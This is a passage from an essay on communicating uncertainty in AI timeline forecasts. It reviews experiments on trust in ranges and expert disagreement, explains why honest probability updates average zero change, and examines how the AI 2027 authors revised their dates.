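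In the other experiments, which varied the wording and the topic, making the range half or twice as wide had little effect, perhaps because readers had nothing to compare it with. A range lowered trust when it replaced the best estimate, but not when it appeared next to that estimate. Adding only the word "estimated" did no harm, but readers didn't notice that it meant the number was uncertain. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures on it less to begin with, but a range affected them no differently from anyone else.

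On 15 October 2019, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test on the live BBC News website. An article reported that unemployment had risen to 3.9%. Some readers saw only that figure, some saw "an estimated 3.9%", and some also saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions afterwards, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much. The setting was realistic, though the range was narrow and these readers already had a high opinion of the statisticians.

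People might judge uncertainty about the future differently from uncertainty about a present figure such as an unemployment rate. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in May 2020 with 2,309 people in the UK. Some read the average number of COVID-19 deaths per day in the past week, and others read the number expected in the coming week, which was 591 a day with a range of 371 to 1,081. Across both periods, trust in the number averaged 4.12 for the estimate alone, 4.23 with a range and 3.76 with a vague warning. The pattern was much the same for past and future deaths, and neither the range nor the warning significantly changed trust in the source.

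These results support giving a best estimate with a numerical range, but they don't show how people would react to an AI timeline. Kerr and colleagues used a projection for one week, and the top of its range was about three times the bottom. The invented forecaster with the 2034 median has an 80% interval from 2028 to 2075, so the longest wait in her range is more than twenty times the shortest. Readers might conclude from such a wide range that she knows nothing. Survey organisers could test this by showing people the same AI forecast as a single date, a date with a range, and a date with a vague warning.

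### Disagreement between experts

Forecasters can be uncertain for several reasons, and audiences may mind some more than others. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments from 48 publications, with 38,947 participants. Gustafson and Rice sorted the experiments into four kinds of uncertainty and counted an effect as positive if the uncertainty made people more likely to believe a message, trust its source or follow its advice.

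| Kind of uncertainty | Example for AI | Publications with a positive effect | Publications with a negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known gap in knowledge | "Nobody knows how much computation AGI needs" | 6 | 7 |
| A range or probability | "There is a 57% chance by 2035" | 7 | 0 |
| Science may change | "Future research could overturn this estimate" | 2 | 1 |
| Disagreement | "Experts' dates differ by decades" | 0 | 17 |

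Disagreement among experts looks by far the most damaging kind of uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice suggest that it is the only kind that gives people direct evidence against a claim, because it tells them that some experts reject it. However, their table shows how often researchers found an effect, but not how large it was. Many of the experiments also had small samples, and many found no effect.

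A later paper, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), combined the results of 43 articles and found much less difference between the types. Disagreement made people's attitudes less favorable by 0.12 standard deviations, and ranges and probabilities did so by 0.15. Neither affected credibility. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations. These effects are all small, so the case for hiding disagreement is weaker than the 17-to-0 count suggests.

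AI forecasters can't honestly hide their disagreement, because it is one of the main facts about the subject. But they can also tell people where they agree. In the earlier example of the legislature, two forecasters whose median dates were 16 years apart both recommended buying the temporary scheme. A report that gives only the 16-year gap leaves out this shared recommendation, which matters most to the legislators.

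People's existing opinions also affect how they react. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment in which reading about scientific disagreement over vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents less so. Expert disagreement about AI might likewise make both enthusiasts and sceptics more convinced of their views.

### When the unlikely happens

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested how a forecaster's reputation changes when an event she called improbable happens. They told 291 people about a volcanic eruption and an expert's forecast of how likely lava was to travel 3.5 kilometres. The expert called this "unlikely", gave it a "20% likelihood", or used both expressions, in either order. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness, learned that the lava had gone further than that, and rated the expert again.

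The expert lost credibility in every version, most with "unlikely" and least with "20% likelihood". Adding the number in brackets after "unlikely" did little to reduce the loss, although Budescu and colleagues had found that numbers in the sentence help readers understand such words. A forecaster who wants to be both understood and believed may therefore do better to give the number alone, or at least to put it first.

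Two more experiments, with 243 and 246 people, used forecasts of forest fires and floods. A range of 10–30% protected the expert's credibility no better than a single figure of 20%, and a narrower range of 15–25% made no significant difference either. Jenkins and colleagues cite an earlier study on terrorist attacks that found an advantage for ranges, so the evidence is mixed.

The word "unlikely" may do more damage because it directs attention to the event not happening. After seeing a chart of past distances, people tend to complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the lava will travel ... kilometres" with a distance longer than any on the chart, so they seem to take "unlikely" to mean almost impossible. Jenkins and Harris (2018), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, also found that people judge forecasts less correct if the wording points away from what then happens.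 In an earlier study, when a "likely" event failed to occur, words did no worse than numbers.

Stating a probability also helps protect forecasters from being remembered as more confident than they were. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* gives the example of health officials who warn of a pandemic that doesn't come. People may call them alarmist if they seemed to mean 70%, but if they clearly said 10% and explained that they were worried because a pandemic would be so harmful, the outcome matches what they expected. AI forecasters are in the same position when they want governments to prepare for AGI arriving early, even though that is improbable.

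Forecasts that state their uncertainty in numbers may also keep people's trust better after repeated errors. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, suggested that weather forecasts might seem more correct if the actual weather fell within a stated range. In experiments that Joslyn and LeClerc published in 2012, participants acted as managers of a road-maintenance company and used forecasts of the overnight low temperature to decide whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. When the forecasts had larger errors, participants trusted them less and were more reluctant to act. Participants who also saw the forecasts' uncertainty made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more, and large errors discouraged them less.

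Those participants received many forecasts and quickly learned the results, so they could see that errors of a certain size were normal. Someone who hears a single forecast of AGI has no such experience. Forecasters could provide some by publishing yearly benchmark predictions along with their long-range dates, though a good record on benchmarks wouldn't prove those dates right.

### Projections that reverse

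The reviews of single messages can't show how people react to a forecast that changes. Gustafson and Rice left out experiments that presented uncertainty through several messages in sequence. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) provides more relevant evidence from five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic.

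They found that emphasising the uncertainty of projections could reduce trust in science in some contexts. Playing down the uncertainty could increase support in the short term, but a later reversal in the projections could weaken that benefit or reduce trust. They also found that criticism of the science by Democratic politicians did more damage than criticism by Republicans.

This is less encouraging than Kerr and colleagues' finding that adding a range to a projection did no harm. The studies measured different things, though. Kreps and Kriner asked about science in general and policies based on it, whereas Kerr and colleagues asked about one number and the people who produced it. Being open about uncertainty may sometimes reduce trust immediately. But if a forecast is likely to change, hiding the uncertainty only delays the loss of trust and may increase it, much as confident witnesses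 lose more credibility than hesitant ones when they turn out to be wrong.

### How far an honest forecast should move

A forecast should change with new evidence, so a change isn't in itself a sign of failure. But a forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the average change in advance. If she gives an event a 40% chance today and expects to give it 60% on average next year, she has reason to say 60% now.

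Suppose she is waiting for news that will be either good or bad for the event. Let *g* be the chance of good news, *p*₁ the probability she will give the event if the news is good, and *p*₂ the probability she will give it if the news is bad. Her probability today has to be

$$p = g\,p_1 + (1-g)\,p_2$$

because the two kinds of news cover every possibility. The average of her future probabilities therefore equals her present one, and the expected change is zero.

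An invented forecaster starts by giving a 40% chance that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2030. The first piece of news is good and the second is bad.

| Step | Chance before the news | Chance of good news | New chance if good | New chance if bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027: tests of a new model | 40% | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 2029: results on month-long projects | 60% | 25% | 90% | 50% | 60% |
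| 2030: the deadline | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

At the second step, the forecaster sees a 75% chance of bad news that would lower her forecast by 10 percentage points and a 25% chance of good news that would raise it by 30. Her forecast will probably fall, but the average change is still zero. A few small changes in the same direction are therefore weak evidence of an error, since the forecaster may be allowing for a rare piece of very good news.

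Large swings back and forth are another warning sign. For a calibrated forecaster who starts at *p*, the squared changes up to the final answer should add up, on average, to

$$p(1-p)$$

If a forecaster updates correctly, the squared changes in her probability should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the outcome is known, where p is her first forecast. For a first forecast of 40%, this is 0.24. A forecaster who moves between 30% and 50% every month adds 0.04 each time and reaches 0.24 in six months without learning whether the event will happen. That can occur by chance on one question, but if it keeps happening on many questions, she is reacting too strongly to the news.

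Some forecasters make the opposite mistake of revising too slowly, because they want to look consistent. Some weather services try not to change a forecast much from one day to the next, although forecasts usually become more accurate as the day approaches. Suppose an AI forecaster has published 40% and new evidence convinces her that the right figure is 60%. To avoid embarrassment, she publishes 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% over the next four quarters. Anyone who notices the habit can predict her next change. Publishing 45% when she believes 60% also raises her expected Brier penalty by 0.0225.

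### Median dates that keep moving

The rule applies to the probability of an event, but not to a median date. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060, so her median is 2030. A new test is equally likely to raise the 60% to 80% or lower it to 40%, so the probability stays at 60% on average. But her median will either stay at 2030 or jump to 2060, which averages 2045. Her median will therefore move 15 years later on average, even if she has made no mistake.

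Medians also move as time passes. If a milestone has a 29% chance of arriving in each coming year, the median is always about two years away until the milestone arrives. At the end of 2026 the median is the end of 2028, and if the milestone doesn't arrive in 2027, the median becomes the end of 2029. But the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 doesn't change on average. It starts at about 50%, with a 29% chance of rising to 100% during 2027 and a 71% chance of falling to 29%.

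This helps explain why the median forecast for Metaculus's question about "weakly general AI" moved from 2027 to 2028 while benchmark scores were rising. Each month without a "yes" moves the median later, and evidence of faster progress has to outweigh this before the median can move earlier. The question also requires one system to pass a particular set of tests, including a Turing test and an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Progress in mathematics or programming doesn't mean that a company will try to pass them all. The group of people making forecasts may also have changed.

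The AI Impacts survey shows the opposite pattern. Its 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved earlier in each new round, from 2061 to 2042. It is reasonable to suspect that researchers should have noticed the trend and moved their dates further at once, because years passing without HLMI should have pushed the date later. But the survey can't confirm this. Different people answered each time, a 50% date can move predictably even when forecasters update correctly, and there have been only three changes. Most of the movement came between 2022 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT, so one large surprise could explain it. The date for full automation of labour moved 28 years later before it began to move earlier.

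A better test would be to ask the same people each year for the chance of HLMI by a fixed date, such as the end of 2040. The organisers could also ask respondents what probability they expect to give a year later. If respondents give 30% now but expect to give 40% next year, their answers are inconsistent, and the organisers can detect this without waiting until 2040.

### The AI 2027 forecasts

Few AI forecasts have had their changes documented as closely as the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. Newspapers exaggerated how much Daniel Kokotajlo had changed his mind by comparing the scenario's most likely date with newer medians. The year in the title made this mistake easy to make.

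The authors' medians moved later after publication. In April 2026 they moved earlier, and the next update moved them slightly earlier still. People responding to evidence would be expected to change their forecasts in both directions, though a few changes can't prove that they responded by the right amount. Someone who read only the first round of stories would know that the authors had moved their dates later, but not that they had since moved them earlier.

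The authors also compared the scenario with actual events and estimated that progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later put the figure at 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. An event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about 37 months at 65% of the scenario's pace, 34 months at 70%, and 27 months at 90%.

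The two grades aren't strictly comparable. The later one excludes some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and it uses a revised estimate of how much AI had been speeding up AI research when the scenario began. The rise from 65% may therefore partly reflect changes in the measurements.

A single figure for the pace also implies that the predicted events are coming in the right order but late, when some may not be coming at all. Readers learn more from separate verdicts on the predictions than from the 70–90% figure. The scenario predicted that China's government would bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, and the authors concede that this doesn't seem to have happened. They name their prediction of public concern about AI as their largest error, though they now wonder whether they chose a bad measure of it. They consider the section on early 2026, about automating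 coding, very accurate.

The Q2.5 2026 update also shows where the forecasters departed from their own model. They were forecasting when there would be an "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, got a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 from the model. He thought that was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Eli Lifland had similarly adjusted the forecast from the model behind *AI 2027*. The model's median was December 2028 for a slightly more capable system, but he chose 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

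Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because three ways of estimating the date gave him nearly the same answer. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three. He and his co-authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that supported their existing views, although they tried to choose the values before looking at the results.

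The authors only recently made clear that their dates assume the fastest technically feasible development, and they admit that their supplementary material had implied the opposite. The condition is reasonable for a technical forecast, but it makes the result harder to score. If a date passes after governments or companies have slowed development, the authors can say that the condition wasn't met, and nobody will know what would have happened without the slowdown. They could avoid this by also giving the chance that the milestone arrives by each date when possible slowdowns are included.

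### Publishing a revision

Ajeya Cotra, who built the Biological Anchors model, reviewed her ten predictions for 2026 with five months of the year left. Because she had already published the predictions, readers could check her verdicts, including those that went against her.

Forecasters can make such checks easier by keeping every version of a forecast on one page, with its date and the reason for each change. Here is how the invented forecaster with the 2034 median might do it. In the third row, she has learned that AI systems can complete month-long projects without help. She thinks this is twice as likely if the milestone will arrive by the end of 2035 as if it won't.

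| Version | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance by end of 2035 | Chance by end of 2050 | Median | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 31% | 57% | 82% | 2034 | First version |
| 31 December 2027 | 28% | 55% | 81% | 2034 | The milestone did not arrive in 2027 |
| January 2028 | 36% | 71% | 88% | 2032 | AI systems completed month-long projects |

The second version is slightly lower only because a year has passed. The third is higher because of new evidence. If she published only her medians, readers would see no change at first and then a jump of two years, with nothing to explain either. A journalist could instead report:

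> The forecaster raised her probability that the milestone arrives by 2035 from 55% to 71% after AI systems completed month-long projects without help.

The forecaster should also distinguish a change in how she defines the milestone from a change in when she expects it. If she raises the standard for the milestone, she should start a new table and give forecasts under both the old and new definitions for at least one update. Otherwise, if the higher standard makes her date later, readers will think she expects slower progress.

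Publishing updates on fixed dates, such as the end of each quarter, would also help. A forecaster who chooses when to publish may do so after exciting news and stay silent during quiet months, so her readers would see the increases but miss the small decreases between them. She can still add an update after a major surprise, as long as the regular ones continue.

The forecaster's old numbers need to stay where readers will see them. If they are only in an archive, a critic may find them and say she tried to hide them. Keeping them on the page may reduce her credibility somewhat whenever the forecast changes, and the experiments on uncertainty don't show by how much. But it also lets other people check, over many questions, whether her changes average out to zero.
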